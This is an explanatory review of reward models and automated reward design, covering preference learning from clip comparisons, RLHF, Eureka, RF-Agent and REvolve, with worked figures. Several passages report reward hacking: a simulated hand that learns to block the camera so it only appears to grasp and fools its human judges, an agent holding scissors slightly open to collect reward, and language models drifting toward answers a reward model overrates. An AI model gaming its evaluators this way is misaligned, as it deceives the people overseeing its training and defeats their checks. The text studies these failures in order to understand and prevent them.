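Akrour's surrogate scores the whole run of a policy, so it is a learned fitness measure. A program can also learn to predict human judgement of each moment in a run. When an agent trains with these predictions as its reward, the program is called a *reward model*, and nobody has to write a reward function.

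In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a person gives feedback continually while the agent acts. The agent learns a model of this feedback and chooses actions that the model rates highly. The person therefore supplies reward at every step instead of judging finished policies. Christiano, Leike and colleagues point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that TAMER worked in simple settings where an agent learns quickly. They wanted to train agents to play Atari games, which takes far longer. Their agents trained for 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second, which is too long for a person to give feedback throughout.

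Their answer was to have people compare short clips from a small sample of the play. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more reward from the current reward model.
2. The program selects pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person compares them.
3. The reward model, a neural network, trains on the comparisons collected so far.

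The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The program discards the "can't tell" answers. For each remaining pair, it adds up the predicted reward over the steps of each clip, then uses the Bradley–Terry model to convert the difference between the totals into a predicted preference.

If the totals are 2.0 and 0.9, the model predicts a 75% chance that the person will prefer the first clip. Training reduces the *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's answer. If the person chooses the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.75, about 0.29. If they choose the second, it is −ln 0.25, about 1.39, and training pushes the totals closer together or reverses them. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip.

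People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, which changes the 75% in the example to 0.9 × 75% + 5% = 72.5%. This also keeps the predicted chance of any answer from falling below 5%, so one slip can't produce an enormous loss and distort the model.

The person never says which moment in a clip was good, so the network has to infer this from what the preferred clips have in common across many comparisons. In Pong, for example, clips in which the ball gets past the opponent will usually be preferred, and the network can learn to give those moments a high reward.

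### Which clips to show, and when

The program trains three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and uses the average of their predictions as the reward. To choose the next questions, it draws about ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and keeps those on which the models' predictions differ most. An answer will be more informative if the models give the left clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning than if all three give it 80%. The size of the difference is only a rough guide, however, and in some tasks this method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

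The timing of the comparisons also matters. For the simulated robots, a quarter of them used clips from an untrained policy, so that the agent had some reward to learn from at the start. The rest came during training, at a gradually falling rate, because an improving agent reaches situations that did not appear in the early clips, and the reward model needs new comparisons to judge them.

When Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong using human comparisons collected only at the beginning, rather than throughout training, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. The reward model had captured only part of the aim of the game, so the agent kept the ball in play in endless rallies that repeated the same sequence.

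Clip length was a compromise. Longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame. Very short clips wasted the judges' time, because they needed a moment to understand the situation. Beyond a certain length, judging time rose in proportion to clip length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this held.

### What the comparisons achieved

Most of the judges were contractors who had no knowledge of the algorithm. They took three to five seconds per comparison on average.

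| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Usually only slightly less effective than comparisons calculated from the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning in most games, but failure to pass the first level of Qbert |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Forward movement on one leg |
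| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Almost exactly level for much of the time, with confusion when the background changed |

The robot tasks and the ordinary Atari games had a true reward, which the researchers hid from the agent, blacking out the score on the Atari screen. They used this hidden reward to check the result and to compare the human judges with an artificial judge that always preferred the clip with more true reward. With 700 answers from the artificial judge, agents nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. With 1,400 they did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward gave more guidance along the way.

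Human judges sometimes produced better agents than the artificial judge did. In Enduro, a racing game, an untrained agent rarely passes another car by chance, so the game's score gives it little to learn from. The contractors tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, and agents trained on their judgements outperformed agents trained on the score with the same algorithm. In Qbert, the short clips may have been too confusing to judge. Each result with human judges comes from a single training run, so small differences between games mean little.

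The contractors who acted as judges in these tests also had a lot of help from written priorities for every task. For one robot, the priority was movement to the right, with height used to break ties. For the four-legged "ant", it was standing upright. In effect, somebody had already put a fitness measure into words. The tests show that a reward model can recover a known goal from comparisons, which is easier than capturing a standard that nobody has managed to state.

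The backflip is closer to that harder case. It had no benchmark score, and one person trained the policy with less than an hour of judgements, while the simulated robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper, compares the result with that of a reward function the researchers spent two hours writing by hand. The function multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depended on height and a few other quantities. It produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one in their view. The researchers who compared the two flips had also built the new method, and no outside judges took part.

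Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing in one Atari run. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons much further would bring little benefit.

They preferred comparisons to scores mainly because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. In tests with an artificial judge instead of people, a reward model trained on the judge's comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks than one trained on the clips' exact reward totals, probably because those totals varied so widely in size. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

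### The hand that only appeared to grasp

DeepMind (2017), which developed the method with OpenAI, presented the continuing comparisons as a safety feature because a person can spot and correct unwanted behaviour during training. This works only if the behaviour looks wrong to the person.

In one OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The judges preferred these clips, and the reward model correctly learned their preference. More comparisons from the same camera would have strengthened the mistake. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

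In Pong, anyone watching the long rallies could have seen that the agent wasn't scoring, and new comparisons would have corrected the reward model. With the hand, the reward model accurately reproduced the judges' mistaken judgements, so the remedy was to improve what they could see. Someone who scored finished policies from the same camera angle would have made the same mistake.

### Reward models today

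Reward models are now a standard part of training language models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns from their choices with the same Bradley–Terry formula, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers may then ask human raters, or another language model, whether they prefer the trained model's answers to those of other models. These judgements are separate from the training reward and serve as something like a fitness score.

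Training makes answers that the reward model overrates more common, a problem usually called reward hacking. Zeng and colleagues give a formula for how strong this effect can be when training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal solution, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a bad answer starts with a probability of 1%, and the reward model mistakenly scores it five points above all the others, which receive equal scores. If β is 1, the bad answer's probability rises to about 60%.

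| Strength of the penalty, β | Probability of the bad answer after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% |

A stronger penalty limits the damage from the error, but it also limits how much the language model can learn from the correct scores. Real training only approximates this solution, and a language model that never produces the bad answer during training won't learn to favour it.

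A reward search in which people judge the finished policies guards against this kind of error, because the reward an agent collects does not count towards its fitness score. But it requires a full training run for every reward function the judges reject, whereas Christiano and colleagues could correct the reward while a single agent was still learning.

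## Eureka, a reward search that needs a fitness measure

Eureka automates the trial and error that reward designers usually do by hand. Ma and colleagues at Nvidia and three universities built it for simulated robots. A language model writes and revises the reward functions, and a formula that comes with the task, the fitness measure F, scores the resulting policies. No person has to watch the robots during the search, but someone must write F beforehand.

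### How the search works

The language model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, gets a short description of the task, general advice on writing reward functions, and part of the environment's source code. A script extracts the lines that define what the agent can observe, such as the positions of the fingertips, and leaves out any existing reward function. Each round then runs as in the button-pressing example, but with 16 reward functions instead of eight. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran. F scores the trained policies, and GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions of the reward function whose policy scored highest.

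A run lasts five rounds and returns the best reward function found in any round. Ma and colleagues did five separate runs per task, so they could test up to 400 reward functions for each task.

Before each revision, GPT-4 receives a summary of how training went, called a *reward reflection*. It lists the value of each term of the reward function at regular points during training, together with the fitness score. The prompt also gives some rules of thumb. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a term hardly changes, the agent isn't managing to improve it, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it.

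In one search for a reward function that would make a humanoid run fast, the function had a term for speed and another for torso height. The speed term rose from about 1 to 204 during training, while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 rescaled both terms and added a penalty for using energy, and the fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. The fitness score measures only how fast the humanoid runs, so it would not have shown which term to change.

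### Where the fitness measures came from

Ma and colleagues did not write the fitness measures. Their 29 tasks came from two public benchmarks, whose designers had already supplied a success measure and a reward function for each task. Nine tasks use a variety of robots, and the other 20 use a pair of simulated human-like hands. Most of the measures fit on one line of code:

| Task | What F measures |
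|---|---|
| Run as a humanoid | Distance gained at each step |
| Balance a pole on a cart | How long the pole stays up |
| Hover at a point | Distance from the point, counted as negative |
| Turn an object in one hand | Number of target orientations reached in a row |
| Open a cabinet | 1 if it is open past a set point, otherwise 0 |
| Pour from a kettle into a bucket | 1 if the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, otherwise 0 |
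| Push two blocks to their goals | 1 if both arrive, 0.5 if only the left one does |

Eureka averages the fitness measure F over many simulated copies of the task, so a yes-or-no measure becomes a success rate. This rate can distinguish a policy that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds a tenth of the time.

### Comparison with human-written rewards

The benchmark designers' reward functions served as the human standard. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed these human rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine mixed-robot tasks and 15 of the 20 hand tasks, which is 24 out of 29, or 83%. Ma and colleagues capped each task's score before averaging so that a few very large gains would not dominate the 52%.

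The benchmark designers had an advantage because they had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to suit their own reward functions, and Eureka had to use the same settings. But Eureka had the advantage of selecting its reward functions from hundreds of attempts, using the same measure that was later used to grade them, while the designers entered one reward function per task.

Three further tests changed parts of the system:

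- **No reflection.** When GPT-4 received only the fitness scores, the average result on the mixed-robot tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex robots.
- **No revision.** Writing 32 reward functions in a single round worked less well than two rounds of 16, on both benchmarks.
- **A weaker model.** With GPT-3.5, results declined but still matched or beat the human rewards on most of the mixed-robot tasks.

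Ma and colleagues calculated Eureka's rewards and the human ones for the same behaviour and found that they were mostly weakly correlated, especially on hard tasks. A few of Eureka's reward functions were negatively correlated with the human ones and still trained much better policies.

### Two experiments with human input

In one experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4's first round with a human-written reward function and continued the search as usual. The result beat both the human reward function and ordinary Eureka on every task they selected for this test.

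In the kettle task, the human-written reward function subtracted 1 point per unit of distance between the fingers and the handles. Once both hands were close, it also added 2 points for each unit by which the spout and bucket came closer together. Policies trained on it succeeded 11% of the time. The reflection showed that the term for the spout and bucket had stayed near zero, so GPT-4 raised that reward to 10 points per unit and cut the penalty for finger distance to 0.3 points or less. The success rate rose to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less skilled at combining them.

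Eureka still used F to select the winners in that experiment. In the other experiment, on the running humanoid, a person's comments replaced the automatic reflection, and GPT-4 wrote only one reward function per round. With only one candidate per round, the search did not need F to select a winner.

The first humanoid moved in squat jumps, and the person asked for running. The second waddled like a duck with its torso very low, and the third hopped on one foot. In the fourth comment, the person asked GPT-4 to restore a penalty for a low torso that it had dropped from the code. Ma and colleagues had kept the comments colloquial so that giving them would need no expertise, but the person had to read the program to notice the missing penalty. The ordinary search keeps its best reward function if a revision is worse, whereas here the person had to notice when a revision lost something useful.

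Twenty students who had not worked on the project then watched two videos in random order, one of this humanoid and one of the humanoid from the original search. Fifteen preferred the one trained with human comments. It was slower, at 5.58 against 7.53, so selecting by F would have picked the other humanoid. If the students had had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The vote covers only one pair of policies, so it can't show that written comments generally work better.

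### What depends on the measure

Eureka uses the fitness measure F to pick the winner of each round, to choose which reward function the run returns, and to provide the success figures in the reflection. A flaw in F therefore affects the whole search.

The kettle task is supposed to involve pouring water, but its measure depends only on the position of the spout, so a policy can earn a perfect score even if no water leaves the kettle. In the block task, moving only the left block earns half a point, while moving only the right one earns nothing. A search would therefore keep the first policy over the second, although each completes half the task.

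In one of the door tasks, the goal in the description is to close an open door, but F gives a point when the handles are far apart, which means the door is open. The description influences what GPT-4 writes, but F determines which reward function survives, so the search would favour opening the door. Similar problems occur on other benchmarks. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, some policies from automatic searches earned high scores for walking or crawling while flailing wildly.

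Without the fitness measure F, Eureka could still write its first 16 reward functions and train on them, but it would have no score for choosing among them. REvolve's designers raised the same chicken-and-egg problem about driving. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F must exist and be easy for people to define, and they give a stable running gait as an example of something hard to specify. They propose working around this with written human comments, and suggest that vision-language models might one day write the comments from video.

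### How far a crude measure can go

A crude F was still enough for most of the benchmark tasks. F for the cabinet task only records whether the drawer is open past a set point, yet Eureka used it to find a reward function that guides the robot through the whole movement. Two terms reward bringing the gripper and fingers to the handle, and neither can exceed 1. A third term grows exponentially as the drawer opens, from 1 when it is shut to about 2,400 at that set point.

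Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, give figures for the alternative, training on F itself. They also reran Eureka with GPT-4o, a newer model, and compared it with their own search, RF-Agent. Higher scores are better:

| Task | Trained on F itself | Human reward | Eureka | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" running | 0.14 | 6.75 | 5.77 | 7.10 |
| Humanoid running | 3.01 | 5.89 | 5.44 | 6.37 |
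| Turning an object, four-fingered hand | 0.03 | 11.41 | 22.55 | 24.04 |
| Turning an object, five-fingered hand | 0.04 | 8.56 | 12.27 | 14.09 |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

On the two object-turning tasks, agents trained on F learned almost nothing, while a search that used the same F for selection beat the human reward function. The result also depends on the language model, because F can select a good reward function only if the model writes one. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, Eureka's average over seven tasks, including these five, fell below the human standard.

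### Later searches with a given measure

Most work after Eureka has tried to search more efficiently with the same kind of fitness measure. RF-Agent keeps every reward function it has tried in a tree, where each branch is a line of revisions. To decide which one to revise next, it adds up three quantities: the fitness scores along the branch, a bonus for branches it has rarely explored, and the language model's own estimate of how likely the reward function is to produce an expert policy. The bonus and the estimate count for less as the search goes on. Gao and colleagues added the estimate because early fitness scores on hard tasks are often close to zero, which makes the reward functions hard to compare.

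With GPT-4o, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 over the seven tasks and Eureka averaged 2.00, on a scale where 0 is the score from training on F and 1 is the score from training on the human reward function. Most of that gap comes from the cabinet task, where the human reward function was barely better than F, so modest gains become very large on this scale. Without that task, the averages are about 1.34 and 1.19. Gao and colleagues also ran REvolve with the benchmark's score in place of its human judges, and it averaged 2.03.

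Two systems from 2025, URDP and R*, focus on improving the structure and parameters of a reward function. URDP has a language model revise the structure while a statistical optimiser tunes the weights. R* evolves the structure and adjusts the parameters with its own method. Better search of this kind can find a higher score in fewer attempts, but it can't correct a fitness measure that rewards the wrong behaviour.

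### How often the written rewards fail

Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, counted how often the reward functions written during such searches go wrong. They ran Eureka and URDP on the 20 hand tasks, with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model:

| Search | Failed to teach | Exploited by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% |

A reward function was ineffective if both the reward and the success rate stayed near zero throughout training. In one task, the agent had to lift a pot with both hands, but the reward included the pot's speed at each moment, a signal so noisy that the agent learned nothing. A reward function was exploited if the agent earned a high reward while failing the task. One agent that was supposed to open a pair of scissors held them slightly open and kept collecting the reward for opening them.

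At these rates, a round of 16 would contain three or four reward functions from which the agent learns nothing and one or two that it exploits. Eureka can discard them because F scores the policy separately from its reward. But the 10.4% includes only failures that the benchmark's success measure can detect. A policy that held the kettle's spout in place without pouring would count as a success.

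Yang and colleagues want to avoid the repeated rounds. They varied the weights in about 140 reward functions from 14 of the tasks, trained 4,200 policies, and used the results to estimate which reward terms affect success. They gave the language model a list of these terms, and it wrote reward functions for the other six tasks without revision. Policies trained on them succeeded 85% of the time on average, compared with 9% when the language model had to guess the causes itself. The new tasks needed no search, but the list still came from the benchmark's fitness scores on the first 14.

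## REvolve, a reward search scored by human comparisons

REvolve gets its fitness scores from people's comparisons of videos, so it doesn't need the fitness formula that Eureka does. In June 2024, Hazra and colleagues at Örebro University in Sweden released a first version that covered only driving. The version they presented at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, adds the running humanoid and the door-opening hand.

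The judges choose the better of two videos, which determines which reward functions survive. They also tick boxes for what was good or bad, and GPT-4 receives these ticks as text when it revises a reward function. The experiments never test the choices and the ticks separately, which limits what they can show about either.

### One generation of the search

A run lasts seven generations, and each generation goes through the same steps:

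1. **Write.** GPT-4 Turbo writes 16 reward functions as Python programs. After the first generation, it makes them by changing or combining earlier ones.
2. **Train.** Each reward function trains one policy.
3. **Compare.** Ten evaluators each watch 20 pairs of videos, 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better one or call a tie.
4. **Tick.** For each pair, they also tick which aspects of the behaviour were satisfactory and which need improvement.
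5. **Score.** The program converts the comparisons into Elo ratings, which start at 1500 and serve directly as fitness scores. A template turns the ticks into text for a later prompt.
6. **Select.** Reward functions with high enough scores join the population, and the search drops the others.

An evaluator who watches the videos one at a time needs 20 to 27 minutes for 20 pairs. A full run takes 1,400 comparisons, or roughly 23 to 31 hours of watching. That would exhaust a single judge like the one Takagi described, but each sitting here is short.

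Each generation has 200 pairs of videos, so each of the 16 new policies could appear 25 times if evaluators compared only new policies. The real number is lower because they also compare new policies with older ones. Without those comparisons, the same rating would mean different things in an early generation, when most policies drive badly, and in a late one.

GPT-4 also receives a description of the task and a list of the variables it may use, such as speed, distance to the nearest obstacle ahead and recent steering commands. Hazra and colleagues renamed the variables and left out the simulator's name so that GPT-4 could not reproduce a reward function from its training data.

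### Thirteen groups instead of one winner

Eureka revises only the best reward function of each round. Hazra and colleagues object that this can commit the search too early, since a mediocre reward function may contain one very good term. REvolve therefore divides its population into 13 groups, called sub-populations or islands. New reward functions come from parents in the same group, and a member occasionally moves to another group. The number of policies to train stays the same, so the extra variety requires only some extra storage.

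To create a reward function, the program chooses between mutation and crossover with equal probability. It then draws a group at random, favouring groups with high average scores. From that group it draws one parent for mutation or two for crossover, again favouring high scorers.

In an example of crossover, one parent has a sensible speed term worth up to 1 point but deducts only 1 point for a collision, so the reward for driving at the ideal speed can cancel out the penalty for crashing. The other parent deducts 100 points. GPT-4 combines the first parent's speed term with the second parent's collision penalty, so good speed can no longer make up for a crash.

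A new reward function stays only if its score is at least its group's average. If a group's two members are rated 1540 and 1480, the average is 1510. A new function rated 1520 stays, although it is worse than the best member, while one rated 1500 is discarded. Hazra and colleagues set the threshold at the average rather than the maximum to preserve variety.

This rule is stricter than it looks at the start of a run. The program assigns 16 reward functions to 13 groups at random, so more than half of the groups will typically have one member or none. In a group of one, a new function has to match the only member to reach the average. Most of the early variety must therefore come from having many groups rather than from accepting functions that score below their group's best.

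### One reward function through a mutation

In the example mutation that Hazra and colleagues print, the evaluators had ticked collision avoidance, lane keeping, consistent speed, and the handling of junctions and turns as good, and smooth steering as needing improvement.

The prompt gave GPT-4 the program, its fitness score, the ticks, and statistics on how each term had changed during training. It asked GPT-4 to change a single term and explain why. GPT-4 chose the bonus for smooth driving, which depends on s, the standard deviation of the last four steering commands. With the term's temperature, an adjustable constant, set to 1, the change was:

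old bonus = e^(−s/0.1)

new bonus = e^(−(s/0.1)²)

| Steering variation, s | Old bonus | New bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

GPT-4 reasoned that the new version would penalise small corrections less and erratic steering more, and would give the agent a stronger incentive to improve. The table supports the claim about penalties. But the incentive is stronger only for moderately rough steering, where reducing s from 0.20 to 0.10 now raises the bonus by 0.35 instead of 0.23. It is weaker for a car that jerks the wheel violently, where reducing s from 0.30 to 0.20 now adds 0.02 instead of 0.09.

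The formula alone doesn't show whether the car will steer better, so the search uses the new program to train a policy for 500,000 steps. Evaluators then compare videos of that policy with videos of others. If the program's rating falls below its group's average, the search discards it, even if GPT-4's explanation sounded sensible.

### The tasks and the competitors

In the driving task, the policy receives four consecutive camera images and six sensor readings. At each step it chooses one of 33 steering angles and either presses or releases the accelerator, but it has no brake. The neighbourhood contains parked cars, moving cars and animals, and a drive ends early if the car hits something or breaks the speed limits.

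Training one generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 Nvidia A100 processors, so seven generations took about two weeks, or 5,600 processor-hours. Training the humanoid and the hand took 24 hours per generation. Because the searches required so much computation, Hazra and colleagues ran each one only twice, with different random seeds.

They compared REvolve with these alternatives:

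- **REvolve Auto** runs the same search without people. A hand-written fitness measure supplies the scores, and GPT-4 receives only the training statistics.
- **Eureka with human feedback** uses people's ratings to select the best reward function of each generation, and GPT-4 revises it with the help of their ticks.
- **Eureka Auto** is the original method, with a hand-written fitness measure.
- **The expert-written reward** is a single reward function for each task. For driving, the researchers had tuned its weights. For the other tasks, they used the reward functions supplied with the simulation library.
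- **A human driver**, in the driving task only, controlled the simulated car with a steering wheel.

The expert-written rewards are a weak standard. The tuning table for the driving reward lists 17 combinations of weights, all for the same four terms, whereas each search could try 112 different programs. Beating the expert-written rewards shows that the searches work, but not that they would outperform an expert given the same number of attempts.

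### Ratings by fresh evaluators

For the final test, Hazra and colleagues recruited evaluators who had not judged any policy during the searches. They compared videos of the best policy from each method, and the comparisons again became Elo ratings:

| Method | Driving | Humanoid running | Door opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve Auto | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
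| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka Auto | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

REvolve's policy ranked above every other learned policy in all three tasks. In driving, it scored 11 points below the human, a gap at which evaluators would be expected to prefer the human in about 52% of comparisons.

That near-tie is uncertain. In the June 2024 version of the paper, the human driver led by 61 points, which predicts winning about 59% of comparisons. Both versions print the same winning program for driving, with the same score on the hand-written measure, so the gap may have narrowed because the evaluators, opponents or videos changed rather than because the car drove much better. Videos of 30 to 40 seconds also reveal little about rare crashes, which matter a great deal on a real road.

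The ratings are more useful for comparing the learned policies, because the four automated searches combine two search methods with two kinds of feedback. The differences between them show how much each change was worth, in rating points:

| Change | Driving | Humanoid running | Door opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| From automatic to human feedback, in REvolve | +46 | +72 | +70 |
| From automatic to human feedback, in Eureka | +88 | +123 | +79 |
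| From Eureka to REvolve, with human feedback | +76 | +29 | +72 |
| From Eureka to REvolve, with automatic feedback | +118 | +80 | +81 |

Human feedback helped in all six comparisons, and so did the REvolve search. In driving, the task that motivated the project, changing the search method helped more than adding human feedback. REvolve Auto, which used no human judgement during the search, beat Eureka with human feedback by 30 points in that task. It led by an insignificant 2 points in door opening and was 43 points behind in humanoid running. So human judgement can't explain all of REvolve's lead over the original Eureka.

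The search method looks even more important on the hand-written driving measure. In the June 2024 version, which used a single run of each method, Hazra and colleagues reported scores of 0.84 for REvolve, 0.81 for REvolve Auto, 0.72 for Eureka with human feedback and 0.70 for Eureka Auto. Switching from Eureka's search to REvolve's added 0.11 or 0.12, while human feedback added 0.02 or 0.03.

Crossover, which Eureka lacks, may be part of the reason. Hazra and colleagues tested the driving search with mutation alone, crossover alone and both together. Using both worked best, and mutation alone worked worst. They did not report a test without the 13 groups or without the rule about averages, so it is unclear how much those features contributed.

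### What the winning programs reward

The winning programs are short enough to check by hand. As Hazra and colleagues print them, several terms don't do what their names suggest.

The best reward program for driving from the human-guided search has terms for speed, position and smooth steering, and it caps the total at 1. Between 9.0 and 10.5 metres per second, the speed term alone is at least 1.5, so a car that doesn't crash earns the full reward however roughly it steers. Position and smoothness affect the reward only at other speeds.

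The program also gives −1 for every step below 4.5 metres per second, the same as for a collision. This reward would fail the preference check that Knox and colleagues applied to published driving rewards. A car that stays parked for 1,000 steps scores −1,000, while a car that drives at the target speed for 500 steps and then crashes scores 499. The evaluators would surely prefer the parked car. But they judge the policies that a reward function produces, and when a policy drives well, they never have to choose between a parked car and a crash.

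REvolve Auto's best driving program has a similar fault. It awards up to 1 point for a clear road ahead and caps the total at 1. When the sensor detects nothing within its 20-metre range, the car earns the full reward at any speed of 4.5 metres per second or more, wherever it is in the lane.

In the best human-guided program for the door task, a term meant to bring the palm to the handle has the wrong sign. It deducts 1 point when the palm is at the handle and about 0.95 points when the palm is half a metre away, so the agent loses slightly more by getting close. The error did little damage because another term grew as the door swung open, and opening the door far enough earned a bonus of 100.

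These faults survived because selection depends on behaviour. A useless or even backward term can stay in a program as long as the policy scores well, whether a person or a formula supplies the score. This becomes a problem when someone reuses the reward function with a different agent or on a different road, where the faulty term may matter more.

Hazra and colleagues argue on their project page that people can inspect such programs and adjust them to meet safety standards. The faults support this argument, since anyone can find them with the printed code and a calculator, while finding faults in the weights of a neural reward model is hardly possible. But someone has to check the code, because the evaluators see only the videos.

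### Where the hand-written measure comes back

Hazra and colleagues' conference slides list a fitness function as "not required" for REvolve. The search can run without a formula, but parts of the hand-written measure were used before the search began and when the researchers reported its progress.

Before the first generation, the task description sets the goal of driving a car for 1,000 steps without crashing. The car should drive smoothly, keep its speed between 9.0 and 10.5 metres per second, stay close to the centre of the road and avoid standing still. The hand-written measure uses the same speed range, with some tolerance on either side. GPT-4 copied the numbers 9.0 and 10.5 from the prompt into the winning program.

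So the target driving speed did not have to come from the evaluators. The door task has the same overlap, because the hand's goal in the description is to open the door as fast as possible, which is exactly what the hand-written measure scores.

A description like this is still easier to write than a formula, because the writer doesn't have to decide how many metres off the path are as bad as driving 1 metre per second too fast. The evaluators can settle such trade-offs when they compare two drives. But the driving experiment tests human judgement only on what the description leaves open. Omitting the target speed would be a harder test of whether people's choices can lead the search to a sensible speed.

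Elo ratings are relative to the policies in the same set of comparisons, so a policy rated 1550 in one run may be better or worse than a policy rated 1550 in another. Hazra and colleagues therefore plotted the progress of all the searches using the hand-written measures instead. By those measures, REvolve led in every task, and its improvement levelled off by about the fifth generation.

Those graphs can't show whether human judgement captured something that the formulas miss. If people had led the search to a gentler, more considerate style of driving, a measure without a term for smoothness would not have reflected it. The fresh evaluators' ratings are better evidence because the evaluators compared the final policies directly, without using the formula. Having people compare pairs of policies from every generation of every search would also have produced progress curves based on human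 judgement, but it would have required many more comparisons.

### Why people beat the formula on its own scale

The graphs contain a surprise. REvolve Auto selected its reward functions by the hand-written measures, so it should have had the advantage when those same measures graded the results. The human-guided search did better in all three tasks:

| Score of the best policy on the hand-written measure | Guided by people | Guided by the measure | Advantage |
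|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, fitness score | 0.84 | 0.81 | 4% |
| Humanoid running, average speed | 5.67 | 4.71 | 20% |
| Door opening, fitness score | 0.81 | 0.64 | 27% |

If the door opened on every attempt, its two scores correspond to about 180 and 300 steps.

One likely reason is that a measure suited to judging the final result can still guide the search poorly, as in the hungry–thirsty grid. The door measure gives 0 both to a hand that never finds the handle and to one that grips it, turns it halfway and runs out of time. A person watching both videos would choose the second hand, and the search could then build on the reward function that trained it. The humanoid measure likewise doesn't distinguish an early fall from a late one.

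The driving measure gives partial credit at every step, so it can already distinguish between bad drivers. Human judgement also added least on this task. Hazra and colleagues give a similar explanation, contrasting the sparse automatic feedback for the humanoid and the hand with the more detailed human feedback. Three tasks are too few to confirm this explanation, but the sizes of the differences are consistent with it.

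The ticks are another possible reason. A tick beside smooth steering points GPT-4 to a particular term, which a low score can't do. Such feedback might have helped with REvolve Auto's best program for the door. It has only two terms, one for whether the door is open and one that GPT-4 labelled as a position reward. GPT-4 wrote in a code comment that it was guessing which number held the position. Going by the order of the variables in the prompt, that number is the palm's height relative to the handle, so the term rewards the hand for being above the handle. However, the human-guided winner also had a distance term that was backwards, so the ticks did not prevent mistakes of this kind.

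The way the search draws parents may also have contributed. Hazra and colleagues say the draw is weighted by fitness scores. If the weights are proportional to the scores, a parent rated 1600 is only about 14% more likely to be drawn than one rated 1400, while under the hand-written measure a parent that scores 0.8 is twice as likely to be drawn as one that scores 0.4. The human-guided search would then have explored more widely regardless of the quality of human judgement.

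Luck could explain the 0.03 difference in driving, since two runs per method are too few to average it out. The difference is also several times smaller than the typical drop in Metoyer's retest of search winners. The differences for the humanoid and the door are harder to attribute to luck, especially since the fresh evaluators also preferred the human-guided policies.

### Scores and ticks

REvolve's central claim is that human judgement can serve as the fitness measure. The comparison with REvolve Auto does not test that claim on its own, because switching from automatic to human feedback changes both the scores and the prompts.

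The human-guided search also keeps the automatic feedback. In the prompts that Hazra and colleagues printed in 2024, GPT-4 receives the statistics on each reward term in both versions, and the human version adds the ticks. The human version of the crossover prompt also advises GPT-4 to let the penalties for collisions and for standing still override everything else. The automatic version lacks this advice, but it may not have made much difference, since the best program from each search does this anyway. Still, GPT-4 received more information in the human-guided runs, even before anyone's preferences affected selection.

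Written feedback can help without a score, as it seems to have done when a person commented on Ma and colleagues' running humanoid. Most of REvolve's benefit from people may therefore come from the ticks, with the ratings adding little. It may also come mostly from the ratings, particularly for the door, where a formula that gives every failure 0 leaves much room for a better score.

Two more searches per task would help settle this. In one, evaluators' ratings would select the reward functions, but GPT-4 would not receive the ticks. In the other, GPT-4 would receive the ticks, but the hand-written measure would select the reward functions. For the door task, each search would take about a week on 16 processors and another 1,400 comparisons.

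## What Elo scores keep and lose of human preferences

REvolve uses Elo ratings to choose which reward functions survive. Each rating reduces all of people's judgements of a policy's videos to one number. The rating rule comes from chess and needs two short formulas.

### How one comparison moves two ratings

Hazra and colleagues start every policy at 1500. Before the program uses a comparison between policies A and B, it calculates the result it expects for A from the current ratings:

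E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

It then corrects A's rating according to how far the real result differed:

new rating of A = old rating of A + 32 × (result − E_A)

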